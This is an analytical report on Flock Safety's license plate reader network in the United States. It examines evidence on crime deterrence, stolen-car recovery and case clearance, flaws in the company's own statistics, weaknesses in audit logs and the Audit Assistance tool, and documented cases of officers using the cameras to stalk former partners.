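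Langley responds to worries about unexplained AI conclusions by saying that a person can retrace every step the software takes. "In court, you can't say, 'The AI said he's a suspect,'" he said at the 2025 conference. Someone who retraced the steps would catch an invented read or a misread plate. They wouldn't learn whether visiting three shops is a good reason to investigate somebody, since every step could be correct and the driver still be innocent. Alex Marthews of Restore the Fourth, a group that opposes mass surveillance, told Kresak that police have not been thoroughly trained in how to question an AI's findings.

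The results may also reflect where police already look. The workup prompt selects people by their arrests, so it will tend to select more people from heavily policed neighborhoods. Camera locations can have a similar effect on searches for patterns in places like Hampton Roads, where cameras are concentrated in majority-Black neighborhoods. A driver who passes four cameras each way on a commute produces eight reads a day, while a driver who passes one camera each way on a commute of the same length produces two. A search that ranked cars by total reads would put the first driver well above the second, although both made the same number of trips. Counting each trip once would remove much of that difference.

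## What the networks add to solving crime

Police often judge plate readers by the arrests that follow. *Eyes on the Road* (Vesey, 2026) quotes the police chief of Hempstead, New York, as saying that stolen-vehicle arrest rates there have tripled. The figure may be correct, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes, such as how many cars were stolen or how many officers were looking for them.

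Supporters claim that the cameras deter crime, help police recover stolen cars, and help clear cases, which usually means arresting and charging somebody. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, police can recover a car without catching the thief, and an arrest may not discourage other thieves.

### Deterring crime

The best early evidence comes from experiments with readers on patrol cars. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned patrols with readers to 15 of 30 high-crime places in two neighboring jurisdictions. The patrols had no detectable effect on crime.

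*Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2015) compared license plate readers with manual plate checks in Mesa, Arizona. A four-officer squad patrolled randomly chosen stretches of road, using readers on some and checking plates by hand on others. The readers found more wanted vehicles, but Carr, in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, notes that they had no deterrent effect. Car theft fell in the two weeks after the patrols only where officers had checked plates by hand. Carr suspects that hand checks were more visible to residents.

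A follow-up analysis found fewer drug-related calls where the Mesa squad had used readers. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that drug crime rose on the routes with hand checks, so some of the crime may have moved there. The drop could also be due to chance. The researchers examined five kinds of offense, and five independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold produce at least one false positive about 23 percent of the time.

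These experiments involved very little camera time. Each hot spot in Mesa got eight hours, according to Carr. *Do license plate readers enhance initial and residual deterrent* compared 785 patrols, with and without readers, at 33 hot spots over four and a half months. Each patrol lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so a hot spot got 6 to 12 hours of patrol, less than half a percent of the period. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, rates patrols with readers "Ineffective". That rating seems fair for short patrols, but it is weak evidence about a fixed camera that records a road all day.

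Early studies of other uses were less rigorous. In Buffalo, New York, police used readers at roadblocks, and a simple comparison showed less violent crime afterward. After adjusting for the season, the researchers found an increase instead. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, studied fixed cameras in Atlantic City, New Jersey, where Sarkos had been police chief. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the city expanded its network, but the city had started another anti-crime program in the same month.

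Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, released the first large study of fixed networks in 2026 as a working paper, which they summarize in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. They compared monthly crime figures from 216 police agencies that had installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with figures from about 1,800 agencies of similar size. (The Reason Foundation gives 3,108 comparison jurisdictions.) Because the agencies started in different months, a national rise or fall in car theft should not distort the result much. In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies, which would mean 44 fewer thefts in a town with 400 a year.

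Other property crime didn't fall nearly as much as car theft, which Mourtgos and Adams take as evidence that the cameras reduced car theft. The gap makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. But they also say departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, and such a push could reduce car theft without affecting burglary.

Car theft fell most where it had been worst, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). Flock says this shows that cameras help most where the problem is greatest. Some of those places may also have bought cameras during a temporary peak, when thefts would have fallen anyway. Flock supplied the installation data but did not fund the research. The study is still the best evidence that fixed cameras reduce any crime, though it can't show whether they deterred thieves or helped police arrest the most active ones.

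Flock's own claims about individual cities are much weaker. The company credited its cameras with an 80 percent drop in home burglaries in San Marino, a small, wealthy city near Los Angeles, in early 2021 from the same period a year earlier. Cyrus Farivar of Forbes reexamined the claim in 2024 and found that burglaries had risen slightly and serious crime had hardly changed. He also questioned similar claims about Fort Worth, Dayton and Lexington. Percentages for small cities are easy to misuse because a fall from ten burglaries to two is also an 80 percent drop.

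### Recovering stolen cars

Hotlist alerts are meant to find stolen cars, but Mourtgos and Adams found no measurable rise in the share of stolen cars that police recovered. The typical recovered car did come back about six hours sooner. A camera can help only if a stolen car passes it with a readable plate that is already on a hotlist, and an officer is free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up instead because the owner finds them or the thief abandons or crashes them.

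Flock's customers have a much more favorable impression. In Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), a survey of police customers, 42 percent of 330 agencies said Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. The company detected over 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026, according to Langley's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). At that pace it would detect 240,000 a year, more than a third of the roughly 650,000 that Americans reported stolen in 2025.

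The survey and the study could both be right if the cameras mostly find cars that somebody would have found later anyway. Getting a car back six hours sooner still matters to someone who needs it for work. Another possible explanation is that the effect has grown since 2023, because the network has grown.

Local figures can be hard to interpret. Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025) reports that with cameras, police recovered cars 30 percent faster, in 15.3 hours on average, compared with nearly 50 hours the year before. But a drop from 50 hours to 15.3 is about 69 percent. The 15.3 hours may instead be the time saved, since 30 percent of 50 is 15. The average recovery would then still have taken about 35 hours.

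An Independent Institute analysis of Piedmont, California, found that 99.7 percent of license plate reader hits from 2013 to 2019 gave police no investigative lead. On its page for *Automated License Plate Readers* (2021), the institute concludes that the cameras "fail to catch the criminals". The Innocence Project cites the Piedmont result as evidence about Flock, but Flock was founded in 2017, so the earlier hits must have come from another system.

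The percentage also depends on what counts as a hit, since one wanted car can set off many alerts. In the Los Angeles audit, recoveries of stolen vehicles equaled 0.7 percent of patrol-car alerts but 5.7 percent of the different plates that set off those alerts. A low rate per hit mainly shows how many alerts police handle for each success, and can't be used to tell how many cases they would have solved without the cameras.

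### Clearing cases

A plate reader could help solve a case by placing a car near the scene or by giving police a plate number. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) tested this in Charlotte, North Carolina, which had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police cleared more car thefts and robberies afterward, especially where the readers were concentrated, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between cases. Charlotte also had a real-time crime center and many ordinary surveillance cameras, which could also have helped police clear cases.

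Mourtgos and Adams found that clearances for car theft rose about 16 percent in relative terms. An increase of that size would raise the 2023 national clearance rate from 8.2 percent to about 9.5 percent, or 13 more cleared cases per 1,000 thefts. The rise began a few months before the cameras went live, so the cameras can't explain all of it.

Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) finds little improvement in clearance rates in Atlanta, Flock's home city, between 2021 and 2025, while the city's Flock network grew. The clearance rate for burglary rose from 10.7 to 11.6 percent, robbery stayed at about 25 percent, and homicide fell from 53.4 to 48 percent. The rate for car theft went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent but fell as low as 3.9 percent in between, so a comparison starting in the worst year would show a dramatic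 recovery. Without a similar city for comparison, the figures can't show what would have happened without the cameras, but they make a large, general improvement in solving crime unlikely.

Clearance rates also count charges rather than convictions. In September 2025, a Colorado officer issued Chrisanna Elser a summons after a Flock camera recorded her truck driving through town around the time somebody stole a package. The officer declined to look at video she offered in her defense, and the department dropped the case only after she spent two weeks gathering evidence. If a department counts a case like this as solved, the mistaken accusation raises its clearance rate.

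### How Flock calculated its share of solved crime

In February 2024 Flock Safety announced that its technology helped solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or over 700,000 crimes a year. The company's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?* explains the method. Flock surveyed customers in 2023 about how many crimes they had solved with its technology and kept 123 responses. It combined these responses with FBI data, used regression to find which factors were associated with more solved crimes, and extended the results to all its customers.

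Two Flock employees wrote the study and consulted two academics, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said "I personally would have done things much differently". He explains in 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. This is a serious problem for the study's estimate, which depends on what the departments reported.

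Flock's 2026 survey, which reached nearly 700 agencies, produced a different headline figure, that Flock helped solve about 20 percent of *cleared* cases in the places that use it. This figure is based on 307 agencies' estimates of their own success. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's actual crime figures, so large departments counted for more, but this doesn't make the estimates themselves more accurate. The company checked that the agencies were typical of its customers in population size, but satisfied customers may still have been more likely to answer.

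The two headline figures are hard to reconcile. Flock says its customers handle a little over 40 percent of the country's crime. If they clear cases at the same rate as other agencies, the newer figure of 20 percent of their cleared cases is about 8 percent of cleared cases nationwide. The 2024 claim was that Flock helped solve 10 percent of all *reported* crimes, most of which police never solve. If police solve a quarter of reported crimes, for example, Flock would have helped solve 40 percent of all solved cases. That is five times the newer estimate, even though the network has grown since. The two studies may define crimes differently, but the definitions would have to differ a great deal to explain the gap.

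The survey also estimated that Flock "supported" about a million investigations and incidents in 2025, including cases in which police only ran a search or got a lead. Flock called its figures "directional estimates". By August, Langley was describing these as solved crimes, writing that Flock "assists your officers in more than one million crimes solved annually". Neither figure measures how many cases would have stayed unsolved without the cameras.

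### What older reads and distant cameras add

Limits on retention and sharing hinder police only in cases that depend on old reads or on other cities' cameras. Hotlist alerts rely on new reads, so they don't need a long retention period or a searchable history. An alert can also come from another city's camera if that city lets outside agencies receive its alerts.

Two cases in Atlantic City show that alerts can lead to arrests without a search. In September 2024, readers alerted police to a man with several active warrants as he drove into the city, and officers found him a few streets away, according to WPG Talk Radio's *Atlantic City Police License Plate Readers lead to Arrests & Gun*. In May 2025, an officer stopped a car after an alert that its owner had active warrants. WPG Talk Radio's *Atlantic City NJ police use license plate readers to make arrests* reports that police arrested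 the owner and the driver and found drugs.

Police in the Brown University case needed a search because they had no plate number, but they probably didn't need a month of reads. They traced the gunman within a week, so a seven-day limit would have preserved the reads from the day of the shooting. They would have lost records of some of the car's 14 earlier passes, but one clear picture of the right car would have given them the plate. The key search used Providence's own cameras, though reads from nearby states could have helped once police knew the plate and the suspect had left.

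In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock's network to find a driver with an outstanding warrant. An alert could have done that, but the network's travel history added evidence by showing repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. Deputies cited those legal trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching the car.

An alert was enough, or could have been, in three of these four cases, and none clearly required a national search or reads more than a week old. But four cases are too few to base policy on, and news outlets favor dramatic crimes that police work on immediately.

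Police search records give a broader picture, but Flock's statements about them conflict. Langley says over 90 percent of searches "without a full plate" happen within a week. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, which detectives might use to trace a suspect's earlier movements. The ACLU's *Despite new updates, Flock’s creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* quotes another Flock statement that applies roughly the same figure to all searches, and treats it as a concession that police rarely need longer retention.

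Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found a different pattern when they reviewed a month of their own searches. The City of Fort Collins' *Flock Retention and Data Sharing* (2026) reports that 51 percent took place in the first seven days of a case, 6 percent in the second week, 3 percent in the third, and 38.7 percent between days 22 and 30. The memo explains that detectives often work on crimes that happened weeks earlier, because victims report late or new leads emerge. That would explain a gradual decline better than a jump after the third week. Detectives may be rushing to search before the system deletes the reads at 30 days, or the department may have grouped its searches in a way that exaggerates the jump.

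Even if the count is right, it measures the age of the case, which can differ from the age of the reads that solved it. A detective searching on day 25 needs only recent reads to find where a suspect's car is now, but needs 25-day-old reads to learn which cars passed the scene on the day of the crime. About 48 percent of Fort Collins's searches came after the first week, so a seven-day limit could have affected at most that share, and probably would have affected less.

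Flock's Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular reads, would reduce the loss further if police preserved reads from around the scene as soon as someone reported a crime. But under a seven-day limit, it couldn't help a family who came home from a two-week vacation to find that someone had broken in on the first night, because those reads would already have been deleted.

Fort Collins also offers some evidence on sharing. Its officers often start with the city's own cameras and widen the search only if they have time or the case develops. The city shares its plate reads only with Colorado agencies, but its detectives lose little because many agencies in other states still share theirs with Fort Collins. If every city limited sharing to its own state, Fort Collins detectives would lose those out-of-state reads.

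Regional sharing probably accounts for much of the benefit. In Flock's survey, more than three in four agencies said they helped neighboring departments at least once a month, and one in five did so daily. Nationwide searches matter more for fugitives and theft rings that cross state lines, but the survey doesn't show how many cases depended on them. Flock could help cities decide how long to keep reads and how widely to share them by publishing, for a sample of solved cases, how old the useful reads were and how far away the cameras were.

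## Audit logs: what they record and who reads them

A city that shares its plate reads with thousands of outside agencies can't approve each search in advance, so it relies on the audit log to find improper ones afterward. Flock Safety's system adds an entry for every search. The log can help catch an improper search only if the entry contains enough detail and somebody reads it.

### What an entry contains

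A police department that uses Flock can download two logs. The organization log lists searches by its own officers, and the network log lists searches that outside agencies ran on its cameras. According to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*, the two have the same columns, but Flock masks the officer's name and the license plate in the network log. A department can therefore learn much less about outside agencies' searches than about those by its own officers.

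A nationwide search goes into the network log of every agency whose cameras it covered. The website's founder, Cris van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, reproduces such an entry from a search by the Houston police:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Redacted | Nothing about who searched |
| Organization | Houston TX PD | Which department to call |
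| Networks searched | 5,888 | The search was nationwide |
| Devices searched | 5,888 | Little, since many networks have several cameras and the number is probably wrong |
| Time frame | September 27 to October 4, 2024 | The officer asked for a week of reads |
| License plate | Redacted | Nothing about which car |
| Reason | INV | Probably "investigation" |
| Case number | Blank | No case file to check |
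| Filters | Blank | No sign of a vehicle description |
| Search time | October 4, 5:00:47 a.m. UTC | Just after midnight in Houston |
| Search type | Lookup | The officer used the statewide or national tool |
| Text prompt, moderation | Blank | No sign of a free-text search or a warning |

At midnight, someone in the Houston police searched for a week of a car's movements. The entry would look the same whether that person was a detective on the night shift or an officer checking on a former partner. A reviewer also can't connect it to other entries. If the same officer had looked up the same car every night for a month, the log would contain 30 lines marked "INV", scattered among thousands of similar ones.

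When a department's own log includes names and plates, a supervisor can open it as a spreadsheet, sort it by plate and easily see which cars an officer keeps looking up.

Flock also keeps an event log, which can matter as much as the search records. It records when somebody edits a hotlist, adds a user or changes a sharing setting. In Mountain View, for example, this log might show who turned on the statewide search setting and when.

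### What officers write in the reason field

RANGE Media (2025), a news outlet in Spokane, Washington, reviewed 2,301,239 searches of the county's cameras from the first half of 2025, with data analysis from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights. Officers gave reasons such as "xxxx", "intel", "law" and a single period. The reason for fifteen searches was some version of "bad guy", and only one of those searches had a case number. Misspellings made even entries with a real reason hard to count, because a count of drug searches had to include "drigs" and "drygs".

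Some odd entries probably had good explanations. "Omg" seems to have meant "outlaw motorcycle gang", and "Operation Pimp Juice" may refer to a human trafficking investigation in Tennessee. RANGE also found searches for reads up to eight months old, although the sheriff's office says it keeps reads for 30 days. The log shows only the time frame an officer requested, however, and other agencies on the network may keep their reads longer.

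The log did show some likely breaches of policy. The sheriff's office prohibits using the cameras for traffic enforcement, but two deputies openly gave traffic violations as their reason, which made them easy to find.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain a larger set of log entries, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. One department's network log can include searches by police all over the country, so EFF didn't need a log from each agency. Hundreds of the searches were connected to political protests. In logs going back to June 2024, EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people, often without naming any crime.

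EFF later analyzed more routine uses. Police for the school district in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their plate reader searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks nationwide. The district defended the practice as a way to catch residency fraud. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches because of noise complaints, and several departments gave employment checks as the reason for theirs.

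These counts depend on what officers chose to type, so they can be too high or too low. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background". When EFF asked about it, the chief called this a "poor choice of words" and said that a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order. But undercounting is probably the larger problem. Buford's officers wrote "RV", for residency verification, which made their searches possible to count. If they had written "investigation", nobody outside the district would have noticed. Wisconsin Examiner found that "investigation" was the most common reason in a Wisconsin log, with nearly 20,000 uses.

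A bulletin from the Houston Investigative Support Center advised officers to "be as vague as permissible" in what they log, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* (2026). The center is an intelligence unit whose members include local police, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The bulletin warned that suspects could learn from published logs that police were looking for them, and might retaliate.

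Officers have a sound reason to keep some details out of the search reason field. Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes a Houston case in which an officer entered a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, which then went to more than 3,000 agencies. But an officer can omit those details and still write "burglary" with a case number. Vague entries such as "investigation" protect suspects' privacy, but they also hide officers' misconduct.

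In December 2025, Flock replaced free-text search reasons with a menu. Officers now have to pick at least one offense type from a list based on the FBI's crime categories (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). A written reason is optional unless the department requires one or the officer picks "Other". The menu eliminates misspellings such as "drigs" and makes the logs much easier to count, but an entry doesn't prove that the officer picked the true offense.

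An earlier filter had the same weakness. In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool to block searches that a state's law prohibits, such as abortion-related searches of Illinois cameras. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that they could get a search through by typing "investigation", or even "hehehe". The ACLU argues that the menu just gives officers a list of acceptable answers. Van Pelt adds that Flock doesn't log the searches it blocks. If so, a reviewer couldn't see when an officer had entered a forbidden reason, been refused and tried again with a permitted one.

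### How the searched plates became public

Police departments usually black out license plates before they release a log. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that by January 2026, at least four had released logs with nothing removed. One file contained more than 700,000 searches by hundreds of agencies from June 2025 alone. It included the officers' names, the plates and reasons such as "homicide" or "narc".

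Van Pelt combined released logs into Have I Been Flocked, a site where anyone can enter a plate and see whether police have searched for it. The site shows officers' searches, not where cameras recorded the car. In January it covered about 2.3 million plates. Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* later reported 4.4 million plates and 184 million searches.

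Flock's design made such a leak very likely. Each department that receives a nationwide search gets its own copy of the log entry and decides separately what to redact. Suppose 500 departments release their logs and each has a 99 percent chance of redacting everything correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one department makes a mistake is also about 99 percent. One mistake exposes searches by thousands of other departments, including those that have always redacted correctly.

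A company working for Flock asked two of the site's web hosts to take it down, on the grounds that it endangered officers and violated intellectual property rights. One of them, Cloudflare, found insufficient evidence of a violation and refused. A Flock executive also advised departments to consider switching temporarily from nationwide to statewide sharing. Since Flock sells the national network, this advice suggests that many departments could manage without it for a while.

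On December 11, 2025, Flock removed license plates, vehicle details and officers' names from the network logs. The change applied to police as well as the public, so a department can no longer see which officer in another city searched its cameras, or for which car. A company email said written reasons for searches would also be removed, but the logs still include both these reasons and case numbers.

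Six months earlier Langley had written that every search and its reason "is preserved permanently in the audit trail" of each agency whose cameras it covered. He didn't mention names or plates, and the searching agency's own log still contains both, so Flock can argue that it has kept the promise. But the remaining entry is far less useful to the city that owns the cameras, because its police have to phone the other department, quote the entry number and trust the answer.

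Flock could have kept more of the log's value by replacing each plate with a code that stayed the same across entries. A reviewer could then notice that somebody had looked up one car 600 times without learning whose car it was. Codes also carry some risk. Flock's public logs used to give each officer a code, but van Pelt says his site identified officers, and the company then replaced the codes with the word "redacted".

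### Whether anyone should publish the plates

Privacy advocates disagree about Have I Been Flocked. EFF also had unredacted logs but chose not to publish them, because its policy is to protect people targeted by surveillance. A plate listed beside "drug trafficking" may belong to a suspect, a witness or someone whose number an officer entered by mistake, and a neighbor who looks it up can't tell which.

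Van Pelt answers in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that "the plates are the point". Flock's business depends on treating plates as unprotected information, so he sees no basis for protecting them only when they appear in records of what police did. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Agency Redactions* argues, more practically, that without a plate, nobody can tell one "investigation" from another or spot stalking.

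Some evidence supports the practical argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the site's data to report that a Georgia police chief, later charged with stalking, had looked up a woman and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. But the Houston bulletin was right that a suspect could check the site. 404 Media says the claim that people were using it to retaliate lacks evidence, but the site could compromise an investigation without any violence, because a car thief who finds a recent search for the stolen car could abandon it.

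As a compromise, the ACLU's model state law would exempt plates from public records requests but make public the figures on searches and officers' stated reasons, except for active investigations. People could request the data on their own vehicles. If that right covered searches as well as reads, it would give a stalking victim most of what van Pelt's site offers without making the information public. It would help only people who already suspected something, and police would need a way to delay answers to actual suspects. Even so, it seems a better permanent arrangement than relying on clerks forgetting to redact the logs.

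### What departments choose to publish

Many departments also publish a *transparency portal*, a web page hosted by Flock that shows their policy, retention period, sharing partners and search activity. Seets (2026) examined 1,517 of these portals in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center. According to *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026), a local news report, Seets found that agencies differ substantially in how much they disclose, how long they keep reads and how they share them.

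Flock has about 7,000 law enforcement customers by its own recent count, so fewer than a quarter have a portal in Pew's set. Publishing a portal is largely voluntary, and departments that do it are probably more open than the rest, so Pew's results may make the network as a whole look better than it is. Pew also had to count cameras from a map made by volunteers because Flock doesn't publish a full list.

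Flock Safety also lets a department remove the reason and case number from the search log on its public portal, leaving little besides dates and network counts. The ACLU of Rhode Island (2026) found that police in Tiverton hadn't activated the portal their own policy required until the group pointed it out. Coventry had cameras but no portal.

Public logs may be unreliable too. *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* (van Pelt, 2026) compares daily downloads of the log from West Des Moines, Iowa, and finds that 3 to 7 percent of entries changed from one file to the next. On March 23, the log listed a search at 8:37 p.m. on March 4, with the reason "invest". A day later, that entry was gone and a similar one at 8:26 p.m. had taken its place.

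Van Pelt suspects that Flock's software gathers entries from several databases, some of which are sometimes unavailable. The portal may instead show only one of several near-identical searches and pick a different one each day. Neither explanation implies that anyone deleted evidence, but an auditor checking whether an officer was on duty at the time of a search would get a different answer depending on the day. Van Pelt hasn't confirmed the problem in the logs that police use internally.

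### Too many entries to read

Spokane County's cameras received about 92,000 searches a week. At one minute per search, reviewing them would take more than 1,500 hours, so the county would need nearly 40 full-time employees to read the log. Van Pelt more recently estimated that a town in the national pool receives 150,000 searches a week, which would require more than 60 reviewers at the same pace. The Spokane County sheriff's own staff ran fewer than 5 percent as many searches as the county's cameras received, so checking only those is far more manageable.

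A department could instead check a random sample of outside searches. This would show how common blank case numbers are, but it would seldom catch an individual officer's misuse. If an officer ran five improper searches and reviewers checked 1 percent of the log, they would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of them. Even then, the search would probably look like all the other "investigations".

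Audits sometimes work. The San Francisco police audit that exposed searches for federal and out-of-state agencies was routine, according to the Flock spokesperson Bradley quotes. But according to van Pelt's site, departments answering records requests regularly don't know where to find their logs, even when their policies have long required audits. Although the site has an interest in making police look careless, the claim fits Tiverton's unused portal and the size of the task.

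### Audit Assistance and the August 2026 safeguards

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that scans a department's searches for unusual behavior and reports it to an administrator. It looks for signs like repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Techlicious (2026) adds that it can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them.

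The tool was optional, and by August about a third of Flock's police customers had turned it on. That month, a week after The Washington Post reported on at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, Langley announced that every police customer would have to use it by the end of the year. He told the Post that he had expected local officials to require such features themselves, "and they haven't".

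Other safeguards came with it:

- Flock will automatically suspend users whose searches meet its criteria for abnormal behavior, until an administrator reviews them.
- Officers will have to enter a case code for every search. They can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
- Cities can choose which types of offense outside agencies may search their reads for, so a city could allow searches for stolen cars and block immigration enforcement.
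- Seven days becomes the default retention period as well as the recommended one. Existing customers keep their current periods, and a department can go as high as a year with approval from an elected official or governing body.

The offense filter relies on the same menu, where officers can already choose a false answer. A case code is harder to fake if a supervisor compares it with the department's files, but requiring one without that check only ensures that the officer types something. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls for police to get a warrant before they search a vehicle's past movements, which would leave the decision to a judge.

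The ACLU objects to Audit Assistance mainly because nobody independent has tested it. Flock points to officers arrested after the tool flagged them, and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credits it with exposing deputies there. These cases show that the tool can catch some misuse, but as the ACLU says, nobody can tell whether it catches 95 percent of offending officers or 5 percent without knowing how many there are. Flock could keep the tool's criteria secret and still let researchers plant fake misuse in a test log and count how much the tool finds.

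The tool should also be tested for false alarms, particularly now that a flag can lock an officer out. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are misusing the system, and the tool flags nine of them along with 2 percent of the honest users. It would flag about 209 people, of whom about 200 had done nothing wrong. For example, a detective hunting a fugitive may have good reason to search for one plate dozens of times at night. Administrators who keep clearing honest users could easily start to clear everyone, including those who misuse the system.

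### The Albany investigator

In September 2026 the sheriff of Albany County, New York, announced charges against Laurie Moore, a former investigator in his office. The office says Moore ran more than 4,000 Flock searches with no legitimate purpose, about 3,000 of them for an ex-girlfriend's car. WPXI's *Investigator accused of misusing Flock cameras more than 4,000 times* reports that she also searched for four other plates hundreds of times each. She allegedly entered fake reasons for the searches.

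The log recorded all 3,000 searches for the car, which would have taken 300 days even at ten a day. Ranking plates by number of searches would have put that car at or near the top. But the office checked its staff's searches only after an outside source tipped it off, according to WSHU's *Albany County Sheriff's investigator searched Flock cameras for ex's car 3,000 times* (2026). This first thorough look at the logs turned up a second suspected case, and the office also suspended a member of the sheriff's command staff.

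Langley has said of such cases that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". In Albany, however, someone outside the office raised the alarm, and the log supplied the evidence. That evidence is still valuable because, as Flock Safety argues in its own defense, an officer who follows somebody in a car leaves no such record. But without the system, an officer could not track a car 3,000 times from a desk.

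Audit Assistance looks for repeated searches for one plate, so it would very probably have flagged Moore if the office had turned it on. It is less likely to catch an officer who looks up a former partner three times, even though three searches could be enough to find out where she has moved. The case code might not have stopped Moore, because someone willing to invent a reason could also invent a number or use a real one from another case.

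The sheriff has since introduced monthly audits, mandatory case numbers and supervisor approval for searches. Approval is the strictest of these because a second person must agree before the search is run, but it may be hard to sustain in a busy office. Staff at the Spokane sheriff's office ran more than 550 searches a day, and a supervisor with that many requests would have little time to question any of them.

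All of these checks work only if the reviewer is honest. In some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator, so Audit Assistance would send its warnings about the chief to the chief. The Post found chiefs among the officers fired or charged for misuse. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for agencywide audits or outside supervision. Flock could help by sending any flag on an administrator's searches to someone outside the department.

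## Documented misuse and exposed data

Most of the officers known to have misused a license plate reader network used a valid login to look up someone they knew. Other cases are harder to judge because police were doing their jobs and the dispute is over the purpose of the search. Flock Safety has also exposed live video and search records to the public, and its sales staff have used a customer's live cameras in product demonstrations.

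### Officers who looked up people they knew

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (August 2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. The reporters worked from police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, an ex's new partner or women they wanted to meet. In other cases the authorities hadn't identified the target, so the true share could be higher.

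A few days earlier, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) had counted at least 28 cases. It uses a narrower definition, counting only cases with a clear romantic motive, in which an officer allegedly tracked a current or former partner or a stranger they were attracted to. The institute relies on news reports and public records, and it was the first to compile some of the Post's cases, so the two counts overlap and can't be added together. Both include people who have been accused but not convicted.

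One case comes from Sedgwick, a small city near Wichita, Kansas. The *Integrity Bulletin* (2025) from KSCPOST, the state commission that certifies police officers, reports that an officer ran his ex-girlfriend's plate through Flock 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. He also used a police vehicle to follow the couple outside the city limits, found the woman during "intimate activity" and told her to get back to town. He first claimed that the searches were legitimate police work, then admitted that jealousy was involved. The commission revoked his certification. The bulletin doesn't name him, but KCUR's *Kansas lawsuit challenges Wichita Police license plate cameras as unconstitutional* (2026) identifies him as Lee Nygaard, the city's police chief, who resigned.

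A police lieutenant in nearby Kechi pleaded guilty in 2023 to computer crime and stalking for tracking his estranged wife (Sedgwick County District Attorney, 2023). She told police that he had described her children's day care center, which she had kept secret from him out of fear.

As police chief of Braselton, Georgia, Michael Steffman looked up his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her daughter about 600 times. He worked 15 miles from Bakely's home, yet he texted her about trips to the doctor or the grocery store, sometimes within minutes. Bakely put up cameras around her house and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. In July 2024, Steffman told her that he had used a Flock camera and promised never to look again. His searches for her car spanned about 13 months and stopped in August 2025, so most of them must have come after the promise. Many took place between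 midnight and 4 a.m.

Bakely asked for a restraining order that August. The judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but refused because Bakely had no evidence of current stalking. The evidence was in the audit log of the department Steffman ran, but she found the searches only later, on Have I Been Flocked. The judge had suggested a complaint to the county sheriff, who passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Its agents arrested Steffman in November 2025. He died the following April, before trial.

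Langley has called a case like this one a trade-off he can accept, given the investigations his company supports. He said the chief "was going to do this, one way or another". Steffman might well have harassed Bakely without Flock, but he could hardly have done so from 15 miles away.

A court order doesn't necessarily stop an officer from misusing the system. In Shively, Kentucky, officer Asad Zahir allegedly searched 2,048 times between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child, including 241 times from April 17 to May 6, while a protective order she had obtained was in effect (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). He averaged about 12 searches a day during that period, slightly below his average of nearly 14 a day over the five months. The reported facts don't suggest that the order affected his access to the system. Flock's auditing tool flagged him, and he faces criminal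 charges.

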